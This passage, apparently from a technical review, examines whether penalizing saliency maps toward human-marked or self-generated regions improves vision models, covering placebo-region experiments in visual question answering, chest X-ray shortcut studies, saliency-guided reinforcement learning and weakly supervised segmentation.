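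Perturbations become less effective as the number of irrelevant inputs grows. Heo, Piratla and colleagues analyze a linear model in which D irrelevant inputs all equal the correct answer, while the one relevant input equals the correct answer plus noise with variance 1/K. Training with random perturbations gives the relevant input a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 10, this weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant input and 0.1 with 90. The perturbations also have to be large enough. In the example with the flat function h, changing x₂ from 1 to 0.6 doesn't affect the output, but changing it to −1 reverses the prediction.

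## Controlled experiments: does it matter where the saliency map is told to point?

When a penalty on the saliency map improves a model, the obvious explanation is that someone marked the right region. Marking a wrong region and training again tests this explanation. If the model improves just as much, the location of the marks did not matter, and an artifact that shifted them would not have mattered either. The wrong regions act as a placebo, keeping the procedure but removing the information. The best-known experiment of this kind, in visual question answering, gave evidence against the obvious explanation.

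### HINT and SCR

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it, and picks an answer from a fixed list. It can often guess correctly without the image. If "two" is the answer to 80% of the "how many" questions in the training data, a model that always answers "two" is right on 80% of them. Such guessing also works on the validation questions of the standard dataset, VQAv2, because their answers have similar frequencies to those in training. VQA-CPv2 rearranges the questions so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. If "two" is right for only 20% of the "how many" test questions, the same model's accuracy on them falls to 20%.

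UpDn, a widely used model that divides an image into regions around detected objects, reaches 84.0% on the training questions of VQA-CPv2 but only 40.1% on the test questions. Two methods from 2019, Human Importance Aware Network Tuning (HINT) and Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), try to close this gap by making the model more sensitive to regions that people consider relevant. Both score region i for answer a by adding up input gradients:

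S(a, vᵢ) = Σⱼ ∂P(a)/∂vᵢⱼ

Here P(a) is the probability of the answer, and vᵢⱼ are the numbers that describe the region to the model. The score is crude because positive and negative derivatives can cancel. A region with derivatives of 3 and −3 scores zero, although the answer depends on it.

HINT compares the ranking of these scores with a human ranking and penalizes every pair of regions in the wrong order. Suppose people rate three regions 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the regions' saliency scores for the correct answer are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. HINT penalizes the model for ranking the second region above the first. SCR only divides the regions into influential ones and the rest. It penalizes the model if any other region scores higher for the correct answer than an influential one, or if the region that matters most for the correct answer scores even higher for a wrong answer. HINT's human ratings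 come from people who used a mouse to unblur parts of an image until they could answer the question. SCR can use people's written explanations instead.

Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points.

### Wrong regions worked as well as right ones

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the fine-tuning with three kinds of wrong regions. For "irrelevant" regions, they replaced each human rating s with 1 − s, which reverses the ranking. For "fixed random" regions, they drew each rating at random between 0 and 1 and kept it throughout training. For the third kind, they drew new random ratings in every epoch (each pass through the data). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

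| Regions favoured in training | VQA-CPv2 test: HINT | VQA-CPv2 test: SCR | VQAv2 validation: HINT | VQAv2 validation: SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| New random every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CPv2, the human ratings contributed nothing measurable. Even the upside-down ranking, which is worse than uninformative, produced the full gain. The four conditions did not differ significantly for either method (all p-values were at least 0.3). This doesn't prove that they are equal, but the largest difference was 0.2 points, compared with a gain of 8 or 9.

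The human ratings did affect the models in other ways. The two HINT models with random regions were both right or both wrong on 96.9% of the test questions. The model with human regions matched them on only 91% to 92%, so the ratings changed which questions it got right, though not how many. They also changed the saliency maps slightly. Shrestha and colleagues measured the share of correct answers for which the model's highest-scoring region was not among the three that people rated most relevant. This share was lower with human ratings than with wrong ones, but it was still 70% for HINT and 80% for SCR.

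On VQAv2, accuracy fell in every condition. HINT lost about two points less with human regions than with random ones, which suggests that location mattered somewhat. That difference may be due to chance, since SCR doesn't show it.

### The regularization explanation

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. HINT and SCR lowered accuracy on the training questions of VQA-CPv2 from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. If regularization also removes some of the model's guessing habits, test accuracy rises on VQA-CPv2, where those habits lead to wrong answers, and falls on VQAv2, where they lead to right ones.

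If this is correct, a disturbance that involves no regions at all should work too. They tested one by adding a term that asks the model to give every answer a score of zero:

L = BCE(p, t) + BCE(p, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which compares the predicted score p of each candidate answer with a target t between 0 and 1. For a single answer, the sum is lowest at p = t/2, so the extra term pushes the model to be half as confident in every answer. Applying this term to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%, almost as high as SCR. It also lowered accuracy on VQAv2 less, to 62.6%.

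Halving all scores doesn't change which answer scores highest, so a model that fitted the new targets perfectly would give the same answers as before. The gain must come from disturbing an imperfect fit, as the regularization explanation requires.

In this case, errors in the target don't matter because the information in the target doesn't matter either. Anyone who looked only at the test accuracy of HINT or SCR would have concluded that human attention was valuable training data.

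### Medical images: better accuracy without better maps

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) kept the correct regions and tested whether models that generalized better also had better saliency maps. The first experiment used synthetic images containing one or two crosses and a small box placed in a corner of the image that revealed the label. In the validation and test images, each corner went with the opposite label. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got every new image wrong. Training methods that used the outlines of the crosses reduced this problem, and the runs with better maps also classified better.

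They then built two tasks from real chest X-rays. In the first, the model had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in the test set 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the collections differ visibly. In the second, the model had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes experts had drawn around the affected areas.

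The study compared five ways of using the masks:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask.
- ActDiff shows the network both the full and the shuffled image and penalizes the distance between its internal activations for the two.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these activations apart, and trains the classifier to make that impossible.
- GradMask penalizes the input gradient of the difference between the two class outputs, outside the mask.
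- The Right for the Right Reasons loss treats everything outside the mask as irrelevant.

The table shows test results under the reversed correlation, averaged over ten runs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap is the area the mask shares with the highest-scoring pixels, divided by the area the two cover together.

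| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Most of the methods helped on at least one task, but the quality of their maps was a poor predictor of where they helped. On pneumonia, masked training nearly tripled the AUC while its map got worse, and GradMask had the best map but an AUC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing. That is still an improvement on 0.20, which means that the model relies on the shortcut. An AUC of 0.49 is what one would expect from a model that has dropped the shortcut without learning to recognize the disease. Some results varied widely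 between runs, such as those for masked training on pneumonia, which had a standard deviation of 0.16.

When the correlation was absent from both training and test data, masked training barely helped and sometimes hurt performance. It lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.50.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not be confined to one part of the image. If one hospital's machine makes the whole image slightly brighter, a model can identify the hospital from the lungs as easily as from the shoulders, and no mask can separate the hospital signal from the lungs. The saliency map may also be inaccurate. They measured overlap using smoothed input gradients, which can be very noisy in deep networks, so a model could have come to rely more on the lungs without the map showing it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also included no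 wrong masks, so it doesn't show that the gains in AUC depended on correct ones. The circle used in the heart task contains so little medical knowledge that it is already close to an uninformative mask.

### A method that fails with random regions

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, repeated the placebo test with a new method for visual question answering, and this time random regions did not work. VisFIS adds four objectives to the ordinary loss:

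- Sufficiency: the model should answer correctly when it sees only the relevant regions.
- Uncertainty: it should spread its probability evenly over the answers when it sees only irrelevant regions.
- Alignment: its saliency map should resemble the human one.
- Invariance: its saliency scores for irrelevant regions should be zero.

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the input, while alignment and invariance act on the saliency map. The main dataset, CLEVR-XAI, contains computer-generated scenes, so the relevant objects are known exactly. The table gives UpDn's percentage accuracy on test questions whose common answers differ from those in training.

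| Regions used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8 |
| None, but new random regions hidden each time | 39.1 |
| Correct for all four objectives | 43.8 |
| Random for all four objectives | 33.3 |
| Random for sufficiency only | 36.7 |
| Random for uncertainty only | 41.9 |
| Random for alignment only | 39.6 |
| Random for invariance only | 44.2 |

Random regions also removed the gain on two datasets of real photographs, so VisFIS does learn something from the human marks. But the 10-point difference between correct and random regions overstates how much, because random regions lowered accuracy below that of a model trained without VisFIS. This is probably because the sufficiency objective hides the same random regions throughout training, so the model has to answer questions about objects that are always hidden. Hiding new random regions each time is a fairer comparison. It accounts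 for 2.3 points of the 7-point gain, which leaves 4.7 for the correct regions.

The results for single objectives partly reconcile VisFIS with the earlier experiment. Invariance is the objective closest to the Right for the Right Reasons loss, and it worked just as well when the penalized regions were random. Alignment did 4.2 points worse with random regions, so the saliency map's target can matter. HINT and SCR scored 38.0% and 37.3% on this test, below the model trained with random regions hidden.

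Ying and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for the weak link between maps and accuracy on X-rays. They grouped about 4 million answers by how faithful the saliency scores were. When the scores were most faithful, answers were correct about 90% of the time if the map matched the human one very closely, and about 12.5% of the time if it matched very poorly. When the scores were unfaithful, there was essentially no relationship between the match and accuracy. As they point out, this is a correlation, but it suggests that researchers who find no link should check how faithful their maps are before they conclude that location is unimportant.

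### Faulty marks and undemanding tests

Human marks can be wrong too. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, studied GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs with a full list of the objects in each. Because the object detector missed or misnamed many objects, the model's input contained everything relevant for only 30% of the training questions. The usual way of transferring human marks to the input made this worse. It selects detected objects by their overlap with the marked areas, and it labelled an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant when only 2.6 matched in content. Even the "correct" condition of such experiments therefore partly directed the model to irrelevant objects.

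They corrected both faults by adding the missing objects to the training inputs and matching the marks by content. Then they measured accuracy on test questions with shifted answers and complete inputs. VisFIS's gain over a model trained on the same inputs without it rose from 1.7 to 6.3 points. HINT went from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6, and SCR's gain rose from 0.2 to 1.8.

Much of this improvement came from the complete inputs, which gained VisFIS 3.9 points even with the old marks. The better marks added another 2.4 points for VisFIS and less than a point for HINT and SCR. This comparison of a flawed target with a better one measures the effect of errors in the target more directly than a random condition does. However, the correction requires very detailed annotations, and it brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, which has sparser ones.

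The test also may not require the model to look at the right region. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), UpDn answered 50% of the VQA-CPv2 test questions correctly, by a slightly more lenient count than usual, but relied on the relevant objects for only 14%. If a model can get most of its correct answers without using the relevant regions, the test can hardly reward a method for teaching it to use them.

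The alternative test, GQA-AUG, keeps the question and changes the object. If the answer was "cat", the cat in the model's input is replaced with a dog or a bird, for example, and the correct answer changes to match. UpDn answered only 3.7% of these questions correctly without relying on the relevant object. Its overall accuracy was 16.3%, which rose to 64.4% after training on complete inputs. This gain came from better inputs, without a saliency objective, so it doesn't show that HINT or SCR would do better with human regions than with random ones on a stricter test. It does limit the original result to tests that models can pass without relying on the relevant object.

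### One training set, two targets

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, varied the loss, the saliency method and the network layer at which they computed the map. They trained image classifiers with boxes around the objects and compared four losses. Two of them show why the choice matters. The L1 loss asks for maximal scores everywhere inside the box and zero outside. The Energy loss only raises the share of positive scores A⁺ that falls inside the box:

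share = Σ_inside A⁺ / Σ_all A⁺

Rao and colleagues got the best results with the Energy loss when they judged maps by this share, and with L1 when they judged them by overlap with the box. Unsurprisingly, each loss did best on the measure it resembles. When they introduced errors into the target by enlarging the boxes by up to 50%, the models trained with the Energy loss hardly changed, while those trained with L1 got markedly worse. An enlarged box contains more background, and L1 trains the model to give high scores there too. With the Energy loss, a map that lies entirely on the object already has a share of 100%, whatever the size of the box around it.

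The results also depended on the layer. At the input pixels, the best share for a standard network was 55.8%, at an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 69.0%. B-cos networks, whose architecture makes their own saliency maps more faithful, reached 71.7% at an F1 score of 79.4%. At the last layer, every network's maps could improve, and some networks also became more accurate. But in most cases better maps came with lower accuracy, which makes sense when the training and test images are similar, because the background is still useful.

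Rao and colleagues' experiment on bird photographs is the clearest evidence that location can matter. As in the experiment by Fel and colleagues, the background always matched the bird in the training images. In one version, the classifier had to recognize the bird, and the boxes marked the bird. In the other, it had to recognize the background, and the marks covered everything else. Because bird and background always matched, the training images and labels were the same in both versions, and only where the map should point differed, although Rao and colleagues present the versions as two tasks.

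The informative test images show a water bird on land. Without any marks, the classifier answered "water" for 43.4% of them. With the Energy loss, this rose to 56.1% when the marks were on the bird and fell to 37.2% when they were on the background. A pure regularization effect would not move the answers in opposite directions depending on where the marks were. Marking just 1% of the training images was enough to produce these shifts. The evidence is weaker for the L1 loss, where the figures were 51.1% with marks on the bird and 41.2% with marks on the background. The averages cover only four runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points.

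### Controls in studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work often trains a model's internal attention or features to match human marks and uses gradient-based maps only for evaluation. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a small gate inside an image classifier to open where a human-drawn box is, then check whether the classifier's Grad-CAM map, which never enters the loss, also improves. On a dataset of bird species, a score for how well the map locates the bird rose from 0.584 to 0.715. With a placebo, in which each image got another image's box, the score rose only to 0.619, so about a quarter of the improvement needed no information about the particular image. In this case, location mattered for the map but not for accuracy, which stayed at about 75% with or without the correct boxes. Training a class activation map directly raised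 the score to 0.769 but lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

Several studies use human gaze as the target. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked while they steered a robot by camera, and trained robot controllers to attend to the same places. The average success rate on 18 real-world tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and real gaze was a better target than generic rules about where attention should go. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) instead used gaze predicted by another model, and the success rate on a simulated benchmark rose from 85.9% to 95.5%.

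Training a model's attention to match people's more closely doesn't always make the model more accurate. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) compares stricter and looser ways of using gaze to train a vision-language model. The strictest version matched human gaze better than a looser one (1.04 against 0.82 bits per fixation) but was less accurate (55.9% against 62.8%), which resembles the X-ray result. Treating gaze as a flexible guide raised accuracy by another 2.5 points, and after further training with reinforcement learning, that version was ahead in both accuracy and alignment. *CAMAL* (2026), which trains attention on object outlines, likewise reports that attention improves more reliably than task performance.

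*Where Not to Learn* (2026) includes a control that removes the loss on the saliency map but keeps the information in the object masks. Two comparison models are trained with the same masks as the main method, but the masks are used only to alter the training images, for example by replacing the background with a uniform color. This control complements a placebo, which applies the loss with uninformative masks. Without it, a study can show that correct masks help, but not that the saliency map was a good way to use them.

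Comparing only plausible masks is less informative. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), masks from a general-purpose segmentation model worked better than no masks, and masks learned for the task worked better still. The advantage of the learned masks suggests that mask quality matters, but a regularization effect could also explain why the segmentation model's masks helped.

### What a placebo arm can and cannot show

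A placebo is useful only alongside a model trained without any marks. Together, they allow an estimate of how much of a gain depends on location:

location share = (correct − placebo) / (correct − none)

For HINT on VQA-CPv2, with fixed random regions as the placebo, this share is 0.1/8.1, or about 1%. For VisFIS with random regions, it is 10.5/7.0, or 150%. A share above 100% means that the placebo made results worse, so the share counts avoiding that harm as a benefit of the correct regions. When the placebo instead hides new random regions each time, the VisFIS share falls to 67%.

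A share near zero means that location didn't matter for that loss on that test. Location can still matter for another loss when the shortcut and the object lie in different parts of the image, as it did with the bird photographs. A large share means only that the correct regions worked better than the placebo, and they may still contain errors. Measuring the effect of smaller errors requires graded conditions, such as enlarged boxes or better-matched marks.

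Different placebos also remove different information. Uniformly random scores remove everything, including the tendency of objects to be near the center. Swapping boxes between images keeps typical sizes and positions, so both conditions share a preference for the center and the comparison doesn't measure its effect. Swapping is therefore good for isolating information about the particular image, but poor for detecting harm from a position artifact.

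Most of these experiments change the target of the saliency map but keep the method that computes it. If input gradients are noisy or saturated, that problem is present in both conditions, so the comparison can't show what a more faithful method would have achieved. When computed scores are used directly as training weights, as in the language-model methods, a random placebo replaces the scores and so removes both their artifacts and their information.

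## Experiments that train on flawed saliency maps

Some training methods take their signal from the model's own saliency maps instead of from human annotations. An artifact in these maps can reinforce itself, because each map used in training depends on all the training steps before it. Two of these methods use guided backpropagation, whose maps can look nearly the same for a trained network and one with random weights.

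Comparing early maps with late ones isn't enough to detect amplification, because maps also change during ordinary training. Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a photo classifier normally and computed its Grad-CAM maps throughout. The early maps covered whole foreground objects, while the late ones picked out small details. In a run that trained on those maps, the same narrowing would have looked like a feedback loop. Maps can also differ noticeably by chance, as *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) shows by comparing models that differ only in their random seed. Good evidence of amplification therefore needs a control run without the saliency signal, several repetitions and some way to tell whether a map is right.

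### Saliency-guided Q-networks

In visual reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions based on images. For example, it might see a simulated robot and choose the robot's movements. A Q-network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it sees image s and takes action a. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) adds two objectives to the network's training. Both use a mask M that keeps only the pixels with the highest guided backpropagation scores, the top 5% in three of the main tasks and the top 2% in the other two.

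The first objective asks for the same estimate when the network sees only those pixels:

L_C = E[(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²]

The second trains a decoder D to predict the mask from an altered image τ(s), in which the original is blended with an unrelated photograph:

L_SL = E[BCE(D(f(τ(s)), a), M)]

Here f is the part of the network that turns an image into features, and BCE is binary cross-entropy. The mask comes from the unaltered image, so the features have to preserve the location of the important pixels despite the distraction.

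The mask's threshold works like a stop-gradient, so training can't lower L_C by adjusting the scores directly. Training can still make the network depend less on the pixels outside the mask, whether or not the mask is right. A pixel with an inflated score stays visible while others are hidden, which could start a feedback loop.

The agents trained for 500,000 steps on tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk, always against the same background. The tests replaced the background with video, and the hard version also replaced the ground and shadows. The table gives the average total reward over five tasks.

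| Training method | Training scene | New background | New background and ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base algorithm (soft actor-critic) | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With the masking objective | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With the prediction objective | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

On the hard test, the two objectives together gained 621 points, more than the 485 they gained separately. The best competing method reached 468. Bertoin and colleagues attribute the extra gain to a "virtuous circle" in which masking sharpens the maps, sharper maps make better targets for the decoder, and the resulting features lead to better maps. They argue that bad maps at the start do no harm because an untrained network's map is roughly random, and neighboring pixels are so similar that a random selection usually contains enough information.

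That argument is plausible, but it implies that the location of the mask hardly matters early in training. The study doesn't include a run with random masks, which would show whether the location matters later. Some indirect evidence comes from SODA, an earlier method that also trains on blended images but has no saliency target. It scored 430 on the hard test, compared with 375 for the prediction objective alone, so the saliency target was no better than an alternative without saliency until it was combined with the masking objective. But combining SODA with another earlier method, SVEA, gave only 401, so combining regularizers doesn't explain the whole gain.

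The study also doesn't compare saliency methods as training signals. It uses Guided Grad-CAM and occlusion only to display maps of finished agents, to avoid judging the agents by the measure they trained on. Guided Grad-CAM includes guided backpropagation as a factor, so occlusion is the only independent check, and the occlusion evidence is limited to example images from two tasks. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) varies the saliency method during training, with guided backpropagation among the options. But it measures resistance to adversarial attacks (small input changes designed to fool the model), which provides little evidence about whether artifacts spread.

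Guided backpropagation may do less damage in these tasks than elsewhere. If its maps mostly trace edges, they will still mark much of a robot that stands out from its surroundings. But this advantage may not always hold. On a simulated task in which a robot arm puts a peg into a box, the saliency-guided agent scored 184 in training but −72 in one of three new environments, below the base algorithm (−60) and SODA (17). It did best in the other two, and Bertoin and colleagues suggest that the colors and textures of the one where it failed were particularly difficult. Nobody has checked whether the agent had learned from the masks to rely on edges.

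### Training ordinary gradients to resemble guided backpropagation

Torres Figueroa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning Paradigm for Interpretable Gradients*, make guided backpropagation the target itself. For each image they compute the ordinary gradient δ of the classification loss and its guided version δ_G, and train with

L = L_class − λ · (δ · δ_G) / (‖δ‖ ‖δ_G‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two maps point in the same direction. A stop-gradient on δ_G makes it a fixed teacher within each step, but it changes between steps as the network changes. The training is meant to make ordinary gradients as clean as guided ones.

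They tested two networks on CIFAR-100 and evaluated five kinds of activation map. The results for Grad-CAM are typical:

| Measure | Better if | ResNet-18: ordinary | ResNet-18: with target | MobileNetV2: ordinary | MobileNetV2: with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | Lower | 30.16 | 28.09 | 44.64 | 40.89 |
| Average gain | Higher | 15.23 | 16.19 | 6.57 | 7.31 |
| Insertion | Higher | 58.47 | 58.76 | 44.64 | 45.57 |
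| Deletion | Lower | 17.47 | 17.57 | 14.34 | 15.20 |
| Accuracy | Higher | 73.42 | 72.86 | 59.43 | 62.36 |

The first two measures multiply the image by the map, which darkens low-scoring areas, and record how far the class probability falls or rises. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in order of their scores, while deletion blackens pixels in the same order.

Better scores here don't establish that the maps are more faithful. Average drop improves for any map that keeps more of the image. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect drop of zero, although it contains no information. Insertion and deletion depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, and both changed by less than a point, with one improving and the other worsening. One would expect these results if the maps became broader without ranking the pixels much better.

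The gains may also be partly luck. On ResNet-18, average drop varied between 28.09 and 30.53 for values of λ from 0.001 to 10, with no consistent trend, and one value did worse than training without a target. Torres Figueroa and colleagues chose the value with the lowest average drop and do not report how much results varied between runs. The network probably did change, though, because average drop also improved for Score-CAM maps, which use no gradients.

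The target can favor models that rely less on a useful input. Suppose one input supports the correct label and another counts equally against it, each through its own ReLU. Raising the first lowers the loss and raising the second increases it, so the gradient of the loss is proportional to (−1, 1). Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal and returns (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.71, and it approaches 1 only if the first input loses influence relative to the second. The classification loss works against this change, and with a λ of 0.0075 it probably outweighs the similarity term.

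If the network did adapt to the artifact, a randomization test would not reveal it, because the trained gradient is still a true gradient of the network and would change when the parameters did. The artifact would now be part of the function the network computes rather than an error in the map. The study includes no task with a known answer that could reveal it.

### Saliency guided training

*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* uses ordinary gradients and masks the inputs that score lowest. If X̃ is the masked input and F(X) the model's distribution over the labels, the loss is

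L = L_class(F(X), y) + λ · KL(F(X) ‖ F(X̃))

For images, the method replaces half the pixels with random values. For text, it replaces 60% to 80% of the words with the nearest preceding high-scoring word. As written, the formula sorts signed gradients, so an input with a strongly negative gradient is among the first to be masked, even though it matters a great deal.

Accuracy fell by at most half a point on three image datasets, though an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 75 seconds instead of 24. On movie reviews, removing the words with the highest gradient scores lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.240, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training and 0.056 for random words. Keeping only the top words lowered it by 0.013 instead of 0.042. The second improvement is weak evidence because the loss trains the model to do nearly the same thing. A model trained to ignore low-scoring words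 will do well when they are removed, even if keeping other words would have worked just as well.

Synthetic time series provide a stricter test. In ten datasets, a known block of values was shifted up for one class and down for the other, so a correct map has to mark that block. Accuracy can't distinguish good maps from bad ones here, because all the networks classified at least 99% of the test examples correctly. The table gives the maps' precision minus that of random scores, averaged over the datasets.

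| Network | Input gradient: ordinary | Input gradient: saliency guided | Integrated gradients: ordinary | Integrated gradients: saliency guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time. Input-cell attention lets it look directly at earlier inputs. Training on gradients made the maps of both networks, with and without this attention, clearly more precise. For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, precision fell with five of the six saliency methods tested. The declines are small, at most 0.046, and may not all be real, but the training method gives no reason to expect the improvement to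 carry over to transformers.

In the same study, saliency guided training removed a position bias. In an ordinary LSTM, gradients fade as they pass back through the sequence, so late steps score too high. The study used three more datasets, with the informative block placed early, in the middle or late. The maps were better the later the block came after ordinary training, but not after saliency guided training.

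Masking the early steps, which have low gradients, does not teach the network to ignore them even more, because in the first dataset only the early block reveals the class. A network that ignored this block would misclassify the examples, and a network that used it would change its output whenever the mask covered it. To satisfy both terms of the loss, the network has to use the early block and give it a high gradient. This fits the theoretical result that self-correction needs data on which relying on the wrong inputs causes errors. If blocks at both ends were equally informative, the network could satisfy the loss by using only the late one, and the bias might well grow.

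*The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* comes closest to a replication, rerunning the method on five image datasets with two networks. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary training in six of the ten comparisons. The changes ranged from a loss of 5.6 points on a dataset of dog breeds to a gain of 8.2 points on satellite images. An adaptation of the Q-network method also had mixed results, with losses in five comparisons. These runs tested generalization from limited data, not the quality of the maps, so they don't contradict the time-series results. But they cast doubt on whether focusing a model on its own top-scoring inputs reliably helps it.

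That paper's own method, saliency-guided dropout, does the reverse. It sets the highest-scoring 1% of internal features to zero during training, which forces the network to use others. A VGG16 network's accuracy on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, rose from 67.2% to 81.0%. In a separate run on the much larger ImageNet, the share of saliency maps that matched the object's outline reasonably well rose from 32% to 83%. Broad maps match outlines more easily, so this increase doesn't prove that the maps became more faithful.

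The direction of the effect makes sense, though, because a feature with an inflated score loses influence at the next step instead of gaining it, as in the two-feature model with inverse weights. When the method dropped 5% of the features instead of 1%, VGG16's accuracy on Imagenette fell to 18%. The method also worked better when the scores came from a moving average of past parameters than from the current ones. Such a scorer is between frozen and live. Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues found much smaller benefits for ResNet50 than for VGG16, and none on ImageNet.

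### Activation maps as labels

Segmentation models assign every pixel to a category. Drawing the outlines they need for training is expensive, so weakly supervised methods start from labels for whole images, such as "dog", and let a classifier's maps supply the rest. Most of them use class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM:

M_c = ReLU(Σᵢ W_c,ᵢ Fᵢ)

Here Fᵢ are the grids of the last convolutional layer and W_c,ᵢ are the classifier's weights for class c. After rescaling the map to values between 0 and 1, the pipeline treats high values as the object and low ones as background, and usually ignores those in between. These maps are well known to favor the parts that best identify an object, such as a dog's head, and often miss the body. They can also highlight things that tend to appear alongside the object.

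In a two-stage pipeline, a second network learns from labels produced by a finished classifier, so the scorer is frozen. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Early-Learning Correction for Segmentation from Noisy Annotations*, measured how much the second network's output overlapped with the truth and with the wrong labels during training, counting only the wrongly labeled pixels. Suppose 100 pixels of a dog's body are labeled as background. If the network assigns 60 of them to the dog and 40 to the background, its overlap is 0.6 with the truth and 0.4 with the wrong labels.

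The overlap between the network's output and the true labels first rose and later fell, while its overlap with the wrong labels kept growing. The network therefore corrected many of the errors early in training and memorized them later. Liu and colleagues plot this in detail for chest scans with synthetic errors and report very similar behavior on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, where the labels came from activation maps. In example images of a dog, a cat and a bus, parts missing from the labels appear in the network's output and then vanish.

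A single set of flawed maps can therefore produce both outcomes, depending on when training stops. The early correction is probably possible because the errors aren't fully consistent. When one map misses a patch of fur, other maps mark similar patches as part of the object, and the network learns this common pattern before it learns the exceptions. If an artifact affected every patch of fur in the same way, the maps would contain nothing the network could use to correct it.

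Liu and colleagues use the early phase to repair the labels. Categories reach the turning point at different times, so the method fits a curve to each category's overlap with the training labels:

g(t) = a(1 − exp(−b·t^c))

Once the slope of the curve has changed by 90% from its initial value, the network's own output replaces the labels wherever its confidence exceeds 0.8. Replacing them too early makes the labels worse, because the network has not yet learned enough to correct them. The corrected labels considerably reduced memorization.

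In a one-stage pipeline, the network that learns from the labels also produces them, so the scorer changes during training. *DuPL* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can amplify errors. Segmentation training pulls the network's features toward the current labels, and since the activation map uses the same features, its mistakes become more pronounced and return as labels. In the paper's demonstration, the errors in the maps grew throughout training and eventually degraded the segmentation. This is direct evidence of amplification, but the researchers deliberately admitted more unreliable labels than usual to make the effect visible, so the experiment does not show how strong the loop is in ordinary use. Most pipelines weaken it by discarding all but the most confident pixels, which leaves difficult regions without supervision.

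To keep a network from reinforcing its own mistakes, Wu and colleagues train two networks, each on the other's maps. An additional loss keeps their features different, since networks that make the same mistakes can't correct each other. On the PASCAL VOC training images, the average overlap between the map-based labels and the true labels was 75.1%, compared with 72.2% for the best previous one-stage method. The new method also filters out suspicious labels and adds a consistency loss, so the improvement can't all be credited to the second network.

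In the LSTM experiment, the true class labels penalized a network that ignored the early steps. In one-stage segmentation, however, the image label only requires the network to recognize that there is a dog somewhere in the image. The maps alone determine which pixels count as dog, and nothing else in the objective contradicts them if they are wrong.

### Map quality when the maps stay out of the loss

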